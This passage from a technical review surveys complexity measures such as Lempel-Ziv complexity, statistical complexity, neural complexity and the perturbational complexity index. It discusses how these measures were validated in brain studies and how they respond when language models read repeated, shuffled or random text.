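where |S| is the number of members and c is a small allowance. The condition ensures that the two-part description is nearly as short as the best description of any kind. For coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of that length, which a very short program can list. For a string of zeros, S can contain just that string, and the program is again very short. Sophistication is high only if the pattern itself takes a long program to describe.

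Like Kolmogorov complexity, sophistication is uncomputable. It is even harder to approximate, because one has to find the best set and the best way of picking out the string at the same time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues add in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that no formal system can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant.

Sophistication may also be low for things we would call intricate. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a short program with random input almost always produces strings of low sophistication, because "all outputs about as likely as this one" is a short description of a suitable set. In their example, a simulation of cream mixing into coffee, sophistication stays low throughout, even as tendrils form and later dissolve.

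They therefore used a cruder measure, which they call apparent complexity. They blurred each picture of the cup by averaging neighbouring cells, sorted the averages into "mostly coffee", "mostly cream" and "mixed", and compressed the result with gzip. As the liquids mixed, the compressed size of the blurred picture rose and then fell, while that of the original picture kept rising.

The same pattern appeared in a version of the simulation in which the particles do not interact, although Aaronson and colleagues proved that the apparent complexity of that version never becomes large. They identified the sorting step as a possible source of artificial complexity, since tiny fluctuations can push averages near a boundary into the other category. Binarised activations have the same weakness near the threshold. Blurring a network's activity also requires knowing which units to average together.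 Neighbouring cells are an obvious choice in a cup, but the units in a hidden state have no spatial arrangement.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth uses running time instead of program length. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) defines it as the shortest time in which an almost-minimal program can compute a string. For coin tosses, that program contains the whole sequence and prints it, and for a string of zeros it runs a simple loop. Both programs finish quickly, so both strings are shallow. A string is deep if a short program can produce it only after a long computation. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be harder to construct than a random string of the same length.

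Measuring the depth requires a nearly shortest program, which nobody can find in general. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a practical substitute, the time a computer takes to decompress the compressed string. This estimate is only as good as the compressor. Aaronson and colleagues doubt that running time captures what people mean by complexity, because simple cellular automata such as Conway's Game of Life can generate elaborate patterns quickly.

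Language models present a further difficulty because a standard transformer performs the same number of operations for any text of a given length. If the shortest program that generates its activity is the one that runs the network, a page of repeated "hello" and a story of the same length would produce activity of about the same depth.

### Statistical complexity

An observer with more memory can predict the 0-1-coin string better. Zeros and ones are equally common, so an observer who ignores the earlier bits has one bit of uncertainty about the next. Knowing the previous bit reduces this to 0.92 bits, and knowing the previous two reduces it to 0.67. With three or more it stays at 0.33, because the observer then knows the position in the pattern and only the coin toss is unpredictable. *Entropy Scaling And Intrinsic Memory* uses this string to explain how structure that is invisible in short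 blocks shows up in longer ones. For example, the blocks 000 and 111 never occur, though both would almost certainly appear in a long series of coin tosses.

Computational mechanics, a framework associated with the physicist James Crutchfield, measures how much an ideal predictor must remember about the past. It treats two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state, and the statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, or how much the predictor must remember on average. A source that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and then a coin toss has three equally common causal states, one for each position in the pattern, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A series of coin tosses and a string of zeros each have a single causal state, because the probabilities of what follows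 never change, so both have a statistical complexity of 0.

In a comment on Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai's post, Adam Scherlis objected that standard information theory already handles the example. A model trained to predict each bit from the earlier ones learns the pattern, and its average loss falls to a third of a bit. This is true, but the loss is the entropy rate, which ranks the three strings in the same order as Lempel-Ziv complexity. It does not measure how much structure the trained model contains.

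Calculating statistical complexity requires the probabilities of what follows each past, and the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length. In Ugail and Howard's recordings, 128 binarised units could form about 3 × 10³⁸ patterns at a single time step, but each recording has only 256 time steps. Aaronson and colleagues describe the same problem for light-cone complexity, a related measure of how much information a point's past contains about its future. Light-cone complexity was originally calculated using only one step in each direction.

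Light-cone complexity can also be high for noise. If a system holds a random pattern and changes it very slowly, its past predicts its future well, so the complexity is high even though nothing interesting is happening. A network that stored random words in its hidden states for later use might score high for the same reason.

### Neural complexity

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a different measure, neural complexity, in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). It is high when small groups of units are nearly independent and large groups are strongly dependent. They based it on the brains of higher vertebrates, in which local areas are specialised but the brain acts as a whole during perception and behaviour.

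It uses the total correlation of a group, which is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the group as a whole. This is 0 for independent units and grows as they share more information. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* gives the formula for N units:

neural complexity = Σᵢ [ (i/N) × TC(all units) − average TC of all groups of i units ]

The sum runs over group sizes from 1 to N. The first term is the total correlation that a group of i units would have if total correlation grew in proportion to group size. Neural complexity is the total amount by which smaller groups fall short of this.

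Take eight units, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If all eight are independent, every total correlation is 0, and so is the neural complexity. If all eight always have the same value, the neural complexity is 3.5 bits. If they form four independent pairs, and the two units in each pair always have the same value, it is 6 bits. The independent units, which are pure noise, now score lowest.

But the example also shows that a high score does not require organised activity. The four pairs could be four fair, independent coin flips, each copied to two units. This system would be random, yet it has the highest score of the three. Units in an artificial network often receive input from the same earlier units, so noise in that input could make their activity dependent in a similar way.

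Neural complexity is hard to calculate exactly because 128 units form about 3 × 10³⁸ groups. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network*, report a similar problem with integrated information, a related measure that depends on the possible ways of dividing a network into parts. For neural complexity, researchers can sample groups at random and assume that the activity is Gaussian, which lets them calculate each entropy from the covariance matrix. This assumption misses any dependence that does not appear in the covariances. Neural complexity in this form also ignores the order of the time steps.

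### Slow signals compress well

Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on how quickly a signal changes as well as how random it is. A unit that crosses its median once every hundred time steps produces long runs of zeros and ones, which split into few phrases and so give a low score. The unit may be changing slowly because it tracks the topic of a text, or it may be drifting at random.

Repeating each bit of a coin-toss string four times adds no new tosses, but the string's normalised complexity then approaches 0.25 instead of 1. Recording a slow signal four times as often has much the same effect, so the score depends partly on the sampling rate.

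The simplest measure of slowness is the lag-1 autocorrelation, a signal's correlation with itself shifted by one time step. It is 0 for coin tosses and 0.75 for the string with each toss repeated four times. *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* (Montoya, Cifre and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely Lempel-Ziv complexity follows this autocorrelation.

They began with artificial strings in which each bit equals the previous one with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Such a string has a lag-1 autocorrelation of ρ, and its entropy rate is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 − ρ)/2. As ρ rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the entropy rate falls from 0.72 bits to 0.17. The measured Lempel-Ziv complexity fell in the same way but stayed somewhat above the entropy rate because the strings were finite. Strings with longer-range correlations, made by repeatedly cutting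 an interval into pieces and discarding some at random, gave a similar but less linear relationship.

Montoya and colleagues then analysed two sets of EEG recordings. The first came from 51 people who saw pictures of happy faces, with 32 trials each. For every trial, they calculated autocorrelation and complexity in the first 100 milliseconds, before the picture appeared, and in the last 200. In both periods, trials with higher autocorrelation had lower complexity, and the relationship was roughly linear. The second set came from one person at rest, recorded with 53 electrodes. Autocorrelation was higher and complexity lower when this person's eyes were closed than when they were open, and the two measures also moved in opposite directions over time.

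They conclude that simple temporal dependence can explain "a substantial proportion" of the variability in complexity, but give no figure. Their filtering probably strengthened the relationship, because it kept only activity between 8 and 13 hertz, which looks like a slightly irregular wave. The frequency of such a wave determines its lag-1 autocorrelation and largely determines how often it crosses its median, so the two measures mostly vary together. EEG recordings that cover a wider range of frequencies could show a weaker link.

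Montoya and colleagues also say that the two measures are not equivalent, and it is easy to find strings on which they disagree. The repeated coin tosses and one of the artificial strings with ρ = 0.75 both have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.75, but their entropy rates are 0.25 and 0.54 respectively. Strict alternation between 0 and 1 has a lag-1 autocorrelation of −1, the lowest possible, and its complexity is also close to the minimum.

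Some researchers recommend checking whether autocorrelation explains a change in complexity before giving the change any other meaning. *Decomposing spectral and phasic differences in non-linear features between datasets* (Mediano and Rosas, 2020) presents a more thorough check, which splits a difference in Lempel-Ziv complexity between two states into a part due to the strength of each frequency, a part due to how the frequencies line up in time, and an interaction between the two.

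### Learning from cellular automata

Two groups trained language models on data ranging from trivial to random to find out where the most learnable structure lies. Both used elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules quickly lead to a uniform or repeating pattern, some produce patterns that look chaotic, and a few produce complex structures that move and interact.

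In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2 on many rules, one copy for each rule, to predict later rows from earlier ones. They then froze the trained layers and fitted only new input and output layers for other tasks, including puzzles with coloured shapes, predicting chess moves, and the game of Nim.

Models trained on data with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity generally performed better, with correlations of 0.73 for easy puzzles, 0.39 for hard ones, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. For the puzzles and Nim, performance meant how quickly a model reached a set accuracy. Models trained on the rules with complex structures did best at chess. Some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the hard puzzles and on chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance peaks at intermediate complexity and falls beyond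 that.

The evidence for this peak is weaker than the evidence for the upward trend. All four correlations are positive, but a correlation coefficient can't show a peak. The claim of a decline is based on how certain chaotic rules performed, and Zhang and colleagues call it a qualitative insight.

Their complexity scores also describe the training data. Inside the models, they examined attention but did not compress the activations. Models trained on more complex data attended more to the previous ten rows (a correlation of 0.66), although the latest row is enough to work out the next one. This suggests the data influenced how the models processed their input, but it does not measure how complex their activity was.

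Finzi and colleagues measured the structure in such data more directly. They looked for the program that gives the shortest two-part description of the data within a limited computing time. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and the expected number of bits still needed to specify the data is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity resembles sophistication, but with a limit on computing time. They estimated both quantities by training language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. For rule 15, which is periodic, the models soon learned to predict perfectly, and both quantities were low. For rule 30, which is chaotic, the models made no progress, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity low. For rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

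This gives the desired ranking, with both order and noise low, but it too describes a dataset. To apply it to a network's activity, a researcher would have to train a second network on a large collection of recordings, and the result would not be a score for an individual text. A faster approximation based on eigenvalues may bring the original problem back. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) found that, with the sum of the eigenvalues fixed, it favours a more even spread among them, and independent noise of equal strength has a perfectly even spread. (PHi loss is an attempt to get low scores for both repetition and noise from a model's hidden states.)

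### Comparing states of one system

Researchers who apply the simple measures to brains often claim less than the word "complexity" suggests. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* calls Lempel-Ziv complexity a surrogate for the diversity of neural signals. The paper divides each score by the average score of 50 random shufflings of the same bits, which gives the signal's complexity relative to noise with the same number of ones.

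A defender of the measure can accept that noise scores highest and still find the score useful, because EEG researchers usually compare two states of the same brain, recorded with the same equipment. If noise contributes about equally to both recordings, it cannot explain the difference between their scores. The brain activity itself is then more diverse in the higher-scoring state, which may be a sign that that state is richer.

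This argument assumes more than constant noise. Binarisation discards the size of the signal, so the score depends on the signal's strength relative to the noise. If the brain's own activity weakens while the noise stays the same, noise determines more of the bits, and the score can rise even though the brain is doing less. The argument also assumes that the signal has not simply become faster and that any added diversity is useful to the brain rather than random firing. Even within one system, the score may not track the state of interest. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* reports that EEG complexity does not always match the level of consciousness.

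The defence is weakest when the researcher changes the input. Replacing a story with random words adds noise to what a language model processes, and replacing a film with visual noise does the same for a brain. The noise level therefore changes even though the system is the same. A higher score for the random words could simply mean that their randomness has passed into the hidden states.

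## How were the measures validated on brains?

Neuroscientists have no direct way to know how rich a brain's activity is, so they have had to test complexity measures indirectly. In some studies, the person is awake, deeply asleep or under an anaesthetic, and the researchers check whether the score changes with that state. In others, everyone is awake and the researchers vary what people see, from a film to pure visual noise. These experiments are a closer match for work on language models, because a trained network stays the same while its input changes.

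### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013) as a test for patients who may be conscious but cannot show it. They started from the idea that consciousness requires both integration, meaning that the parts of the brain influence one another, and differentiation, meaning that the brain as a whole is capable of many distinct patterns of activity.

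A coil against the scalp sends a brief magnetic pulse into a small area of cortex, making neurons there fire. Sixty electrodes record the EEG over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse 150 to 250 times and average the recordings, which cancels most activity that has no fixed timing relative to the pulse.

Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, so the researchers use a model of the head to estimate which currents in the cortex could have produced the voltages on the scalp. This gives them a time course for each of many points on the cortex, called sources.

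A statistical test then sets a threshold that chance fluctuations rarely cross. In a table with one row per source and one column per moment, the researchers write 1 wherever the response crosses the threshold and 0 everywhere else. Unlike with a median threshold, a source that does not respond gets only zeros. They sort the rows by how active each source was overall, which fixes the order of the bits, and count the phrases. The index is

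PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

where c is the number of phrases, L is the number of bits, and H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads as often as the table contains ones. Without H, this is the usual normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity.

Dividing by H corrects for the amount of activity. If a tenth of the entries in a large table are ones, scattered at random, the normalised complexity and H are both about 0.47, so the PCI is 1. If half are ones, again scattered at random, both are 1 and the PCI is still 1. The index therefore depends mainly on how the activity is arranged.

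Random scatter scores highest, so only the averaging and the significance test that come before the compression protect PCI from noise. Casali and colleagues argue that because of these steps, noise and muscle activity hardly affect the index, and that it reflects only activity that brain areas cause in one another. They also warn that PCI is reliable only if the pulse produces a significant response.

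Three sessions with one person show how the index works. When the person was awake, the pulse activated several areas at different times, and the PCI was 0.51. The same pulse during non-REM sleep, early in the night when consciousness tends to fade, produced only a brief local response. A much stronger pulse during the same kind of sleep activated large parts of the cortex, but they stayed active together in one slow wave. The two sleep sessions scored 0.21 and 0.23. A local response leaves most rows of the table empty, and a uniform one fills many rows with nearly the same sequence, so both tables compress well.

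### People whose state was known

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 sessions with 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with brain injuries.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Partly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Unconscious under midazolam | 6 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Unconscious under propofol | 6 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
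| Unconscious under xenon | 6 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, but able to communicate only with the eyes) | 2 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Recently emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Minimally conscious (some purposeful behaviour, no communication) | 6 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Vegetative state (awake, but only reflexes) | 6 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

The scores of healthy people who were awake did not overlap with those of unconscious people, and neither the location nor the strength of the pulse made a significant difference. One person, also tested during REM sleep, scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. Sleepers do not respond to their surroundings, so this result suggests that PCI tracks more than responsiveness, though it comes from a single person.

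The gap was much narrower among the patients. The lowest score of a minimally conscious patient was 0.32, and the highest score of a vegetative patient was 0.31. Casali and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for a test on a larger, independent group.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, began with a benchmark group of 150 people who could say, immediately or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Of these, 102 were healthy and 48 had brain injuries but could communicate. A cutoff of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions with 100 per cent sensitivity (the share of conscious cases above the cutoff) and 100 per cent specificity (the share of unconscious cases at or below it).

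Casarotto and colleagues chose the cutoff to fit these same people, which makes perfect accuracy easier to achieve. A fairer test used 38 minimally conscious patients whose data were not used to choose the cutoff. Of these, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* later applied the same cutoff to another, fairly small group and found a sensitivity of 92 per cent.

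Nine of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study also scored above the cutoff. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour. The nine could also be false positives. No unconscious person in the benchmark group scored above the cutoff, which counts against this, but severely injured brains differ from healthy brains under anaesthesia, and these patients could not report whether they were conscious.

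These studies validate PCI as a sign of consciousness, not as a measure of how rich the brain's processing is. Alert people's scores did not depend on whether their eyes were open or closed, although the brain has far more to process when they are open. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* also found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with more and less complex behaviour. A high PCI seems to indicate that a brain can produce complex activity, whatever it is processing at the time.

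### Complexity without the pulse

*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review, notes that PCI may be confined to academic centres because it requires at least 60 electrodes, source modelling and complex statistics. A faster variant based on changes between states of the EEG needs fewer electrodes and had a sensitivity of 91.9 per cent. Sounds can replace the magnetic pulse. In *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli*, patients heard sounds whose statistical properties changed partway through. The complexity of the brain's response to the change predicted their state of consciousness substantially better than the size of the response did.

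The simplest alternative is to compress the EEG of a person at rest. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, found that the Lempel-Ziv complexity of this signal fell under propofol. PCI also falls under propofol, but a fall in spontaneous complexity is harder to interpret. Without a pulse to align repeated recordings, researchers cannot average out noise and muscle activity. Propofol also produces large slow waves, which compress well because they are highly autocorrelated. Some of the fall may therefore reflect only a slower signal, rather than anything more specific about consciousness.

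In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) looked for a better measure of activity at rest. They first simulated a whole brain as a network of connected regions and varied the strength of the connections and the amount of noise. They then analysed existing recordings of people awake and under propofol, xenon or ketamine. Ketamine is a useful test because people under it do not respond but often report vivid experiences afterwards.

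Breyton and colleagues compared several measures on recordings from an earlier study. Fluidity, which reflects how much the pattern of correlations between brain regions changes over time, separated propofol and xenon from wakefulness and ketamine with 100 per cent accuracy. PCI was equally accurate, but the complexity of resting activity was less accurate. This suggests that the pulse used to measure PCI may be unnecessary, provided that resting activity is assessed by something other than plain complexity. Fluidity still needs to be tested on new people, as PCI has been.

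### A film, a shuffled film and noise

Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, kept the state of the brain constant and varied what people saw. Six healthy adults lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They watched three versions of a four-minute sequence from Charlie Chaplin's silent film *City Lights*, thirty times each. The first version was the original. For the second, the researchers cut the sequence into four-second pieces and shuffled them. For the third, called "TV noise", they randomly rearranged the pixels within each frame, which kept its mixture of light and dark but made it look like the flicker of an untuned television.

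Boly and colleagues calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the stimuli themselves, using a central patch that covered a tenth of the screen. The film had the lowest complexity and the noise had the highest. If the complexity of the brain's responses depended only on the complexity of the stimuli, the responses would rank in the same order.

To score the responses, they divided the brain into about 94,000 voxels (small volumes). For each voxel and each scan, they tested whether the activity across the thirty viewings differed reliably from the activity during a black screen. They wrote 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, then calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting table. They repeated the analysis with a different baseline, comparing each voxel's activity at each moment with its average over the whole sequence. With this baseline, a voxel that is equally active throughout gets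 only zeros.

The scores differed widely between people, from 1,399 to 16,368 for the film against a black screen, so Boly and colleagues divided each person's scores by their highest score. The table shows the averages and two measures of integration.

| | Film | Shuffled film | TV noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the stimulus | 1,356 | 1,773 | 2,976 |
| Complexity of the response, compared with a black screen | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.593 |
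| Complexity of the response, compared with the sequence average | 1.000 | 0.474 | 0.051 |
| Integrated information (first set of regions) | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.959 |
| Neural complexity (first set of regions) | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.902 |

The responses ranked in the opposite order to the stimuli. Noise scored lowest in all six people with either baseline. The film scored highest in all six when the baseline was the sequence average, and in five of the six when it was a black screen. In the remaining person, the film scored 7,492 and the shuffled version scored 7,729.

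Boly and colleagues give no significance test for these complexity scores, and six people is a small sample, but the results are very consistent. If the three versions made no difference, all six people would show the predicted order only about once in 47,000 experiments. The size of the effect is less certain, because it depends on the baseline. On average, noise scored about 40 per cent below the film in one analysis and 95 per cent below it in the other. (Boly and colleagues also scored decreases in activity separately, but the raw figures they print for these are the same for both baselines, which is presumably a mistake.)

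The measures of integration showed much smaller differences. Integrated information, as Boly and colleagues approximated it, is how much more the present state of the whole system reveals about its past than the states of its separate parts do. They took random groups of 80 brain regions and tried 1,000 ways of splitting each group in half. They also estimated neural complexity from random splits, and they concede that the estimates cover only a tiny fraction of the possible splits. Both measures were higher for film than for shuffled film and higher for shuffled film than for noise, and the differences were statistically significant.

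The reversed order rules out the simplest explanation of a complexity score, that the activity copied the complexity of the input. Somewhere between the screen and the final table, the differences between the noise frames were lost, while those between the film's scenes remained. Boly and colleagues attribute this to the cortex. All noise frames look alike to a viewer, so they reason that the areas responsible for conscious vision treat the frames as equivalent, even if the retina responds differently to each.

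### How much of the reversal comes from the brain?

The scanner may account for some of the reversal. The film ran at 30 frames a second, but the scanner took one image of the brain every 1.1 seconds, or about every 33 frames. Blood oxygen also changes slowly, and the researchers smoothed the images by averaging neighbouring voxels. Averaging 33 frames of noise leaves a nearly even grey, whereas most film scenes would still be recognisable. The noise scored high as a stimulus because the researchers measured it frame by frame and pixel by pixel. If they had blurred the stimuli as much as the scanner blurs brain activity, the noise might have scored lowest as a stimulus too.

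The significance test also removes every response that does not recur at the same moment across the thirty viewings. In a brain, this removes a lot of random activity. It would remove nothing from a typical language model, which produces the same hidden states each time it reads the same random words.

The amount of activity is another possible explanation. Boly and colleagues left out the division by H that PCI uses, because they wanted to know how many different patterns each stimulus evoked in absolute terms. Their score can therefore rise just because more voxels respond. In a separate comparison with a black screen, 907 voxels responded significantly to the film, 947 to the shuffled film and only 104 to the noise. They point out that Lempel-Ziv complexity does not depend only on the number of active voxels. For example, a picture that keeps alternating with a black screen would activate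 many voxels but produce only two patterns. This is true in principle, but they do not report how much of the effect remains after correcting for the number of responses.

Scrambling the pixels also removes edges, shapes and smooth surfaces, and parts of the visual system respond to these whether or not they form a recognisable object. Boly and colleagues reply that these low-level differences mainly affect early visual areas, which account for only a fraction of the voxels. They add that, in their theory, any regularity the brain is attuned to contributes to meaning, even a low-level one. The second reply makes the result less impressive, because it counts a response to an edge as a response to meaning.

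Comparing the film with its shuffled version avoids most of these problems. Both contain essentially the same images, and the scanner blurs them equally. The shuffled version was the more complex stimulus, and overall activation did not differ significantly between the two in any voxel. Yet the shuffled film scored less than half as high as the original when the baseline was the sequence average.

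Attention could still explain this difference, because people may follow a story more closely than shuffled scenes. If their minds wandered more during the shuffled film, their responses would vary more between viewings, and fewer would pass the significance test. The researchers told participants to concentrate and monitored them with eye tracking and EEG, but they used these data only to check alertness and did not publish them.

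### Sets of still images

Mensen, Marshall and Tononi (2017), in *EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness*, tested the same idea with still images and more controls. Nine men saw 340 images for one second each, 34 from each of ten categories. Seven categories contained natural images, such as animals, food and cars. The three artificial categories were coloured pixel noise, overlapping disks and phase-scrambled photographs. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of coarse and fine detail in a photograph but shifts the patterns out of alignment, leaving blurred shapes without recognisable objects.

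These controls are stricter than TV noise alone because the disks have edges and the scrambled photographs have smooth areas. EEG also measures activity on a scale of milliseconds, and each image stayed on the screen for one second, so it could not blend the responses to several images as the scanner did.

Mensen and colleagues measured differentiation as the average distance between the responses to images in the same category. They treated each response, 800 milliseconds of EEG from 257 channels, as a point in a high-dimensional space and took the straight-line distance between every pair. They did not use Lempel-Ziv complexity because it requires binarising the signal, which discards small differences. A category scores high if its images evoke different responses, and low if they all evoke the same response, however complex it is.

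Across the group, differentiation was significantly higher for natural categories than for artificial ones. The difference was significant in six of the nine men individually when the analysis included all electrodes and time points, and in all nine when it used only electrodes toward the back of the head. But Mensen and colleagues had selected those electrodes because they showed the strongest effect in the same data, so the result from all electrodes is more trustworthy.

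Distances also grow with the size of the responses. If every response to a natural image doubled in strength, the distances would double too, even though the patterns stayed the same. Between roughly 300 and 500 milliseconds after an image appeared, natural images evoked larger average responses, which could account for some of their higher differentiation. But at about 110 milliseconds, differentiation toward the back of the head was already higher for natural images, even though the average responses did not differ in size. Response strength is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

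Variation among the images explained part of the result. Categories whose images varied more in brightness, or in contrast and spatial structure, had higher differentiation. After Mensen and colleagues controlled for these influences, whether the images were natural or artificial still predicted differentiation. They acknowledge that some other image statistic could be responsible. Ruling out every such statistic may be impossible, because an image that matched a photograph on every statistic would probably also look like a photograph.

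To test the effect of surprise, the experiment included a cue before each image: a question mark, the name of the category or an outline of the coming image. Differentiation was slightly lower when the cue revealed more. This effect was strongest over the front and centre of the head, away from where differentiation differed most between natural and artificial images. Differentiation was not significantly affected by whether people had seen an image before the experiment or by how familiar they found it.

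The experiment did not control attention. Seven of the ten categories were natural, and Mensen and colleagues note that this imbalance could have drawn more attention to natural images. Natural images may also be more interesting to look at. Having people search for a detail in both kinds of image could help separate the effects of attention from those of meaning.

### Neurons in the mouse visual cortex

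Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2022) examined the effect at a much finer scale in *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons in Mouse Visual Cortex*. They recorded from several layers of five visual areas while mice watched natural films and phase-scrambled versions of them. They used two-photon calcium imaging, a microscopy method that makes active neurons visible through fluorescence.

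The natural films evoked more differentiated activity than the scrambled ones only in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, and only in two of the higher visual areas. There was no such difference in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most visual signals. Yet an algorithm could identify the stimulus at well above chance from the activity in every area and layer. Activity can thus carry plenty of information about a stimulus even when it is no more differentiated for natural input than for scrambled input.

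The result for a whole brain may therefore hide large differences between its parts. Recordings from the primary visual cortex alone would have shown no effect of scrambling on differentiation. Similarly, a single score for all layers of an artificial network might hide an effect that occurs in only a few. The advantage of natural films in mice also depended on the animals' arousal and whether they were running. This makes it harder to treat differentiation as a property of the stimulus alone, and it fits the worry about attention in the human studies.

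### Reliance on human report

In people, these studies usually compare the scores with what the subjects say. *Consciousness and complexity* explains that, by convention, researchers studying states of consciousness count a person as conscious if the person reports an experience, at the time or afterwards, or shows minimal but reliable behavioural signs, and as unconscious otherwise. Someone who had an experience under anaesthesia but forgot it before waking would count as unconscious. PCI's perfect accuracy in the benchmark group therefore means that its results matched the reports in every case, but the reports may occasionally be wrong.

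In the film study, Boly and colleagues considered it obvious that a film contains more distinct experiences than its shuffled version, and that both contain more than noise. They did not ask viewers to rate how meaningful each version was. Mensen and colleagues asked each man to rate how distinct the images in each category were. Ratings of differences in content, such as a person's age, correlated significantly with differentiation in seven of the nine men, while ratings of simpler features, such as hair colour, did so in only three. This is the most direct evidence that the score follows what people perceive, although it too depends on their judgement.

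The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because Giulio Tononi is an author of both PCI studies, the film and image experiments, and the mouse study. He also developed integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on a system's power to affect itself as an irreducible whole. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) defines a counterpart of the measured differentiation within this theory and illustrates it with simple simulated systems. One can accept the empirical results without accepting the theory, but replications by groups that favor other theories would make the results more convincing.

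Researchers cannot calibrate a cutoff in the same way without subjects' reports. The 0.31 cutoff comes from human brains and a particular recording method, and it has no established meaning for anything else. Researchers who apply a PCI-style test to artificial agents therefore need a different standard.

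## How do language models' scores respond to repeated, shuffled and random text?

In the brain experiments, a film evoked more complex activity than visual noise, although the noise was the more complex stimulus. Several groups have run similar tests on language models. They keep the model fixed, alter the text in a known way and score the hidden states at each layer. When the score is computed from the hidden states of the tokens in a single text, repetition usually lowers it and randomness usually raises it, so random text scores highest. This order can change when the score is computed across many texts.

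### Ordinary text, layer by layer

Skean and colleagues calculated the matrix-based entropy of all the hidden states within a passage, which they call its prompt entropy. In Pythia-410M, a small transformer, the prompt entropy of Wikipedia passages dips in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found a similar curve in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the entropy starts high, falls sharply and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B it also starts high, falls and rises again, peaking at layer 28.

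BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, has high entropy in all its layers. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture has the same dip as Pythia, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to step-by-step prediction rather than to language. Step-by-step prediction cannot be the whole explanation, because Mamba, a language model with a different design, also predicts the next token but has a much flatter curve.

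Because scores vary so much with depth, a comparison between two texts is only meaningful at the same layer.

### Repetition and random tokens

Skean and colleagues then altered the Wikipedia passages. To add repetition, they replaced each token, with probability p, by a token from the same passage. In their example, the word "Mint" replaces more and more of a sentence about gold coins as p increases. To add randomness, they drew the replacements uniformly from the model's vocabulary, so at p = 1 the text was entirely random.

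Entropy in the middle layers fell sharply as the text became more repetitive. Adding randomness raised entropy, mainly in the first few layers. Entropy also rose with passage length, but more slowly once Skean and colleagues normalised for length. They plot these results as curves without giving numerical values, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare with those in other studies.

Part of this pattern is already present in the input. Ordinary English repeats words such as "the", and every occurrence of a token has the same vector at the input. A hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 usually contain no repeats, so their vectors spread over more directions than those of ordinary English even before the network processes them.

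For Pythia, the result for text that repeats a single token can also be predicted without running the model. Position affects only the weights that attention gives to earlier tokens. If a passage consists entirely of "hello", attention averages identical vectors, so the result is the same whatever the weights are. The hidden states therefore remain identical in every layer, and the entropy is 0 even in an untrained model. In GPT-2, the hidden states would differ because the model adds a different vector at each position. Partial repetition is more informative about what a model has learned. Skean and colleagues take the drop in entropy in the middle layers as a sign that the model encodes repetitive patterns and discards the redundancy.

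### Shuffling the tokens

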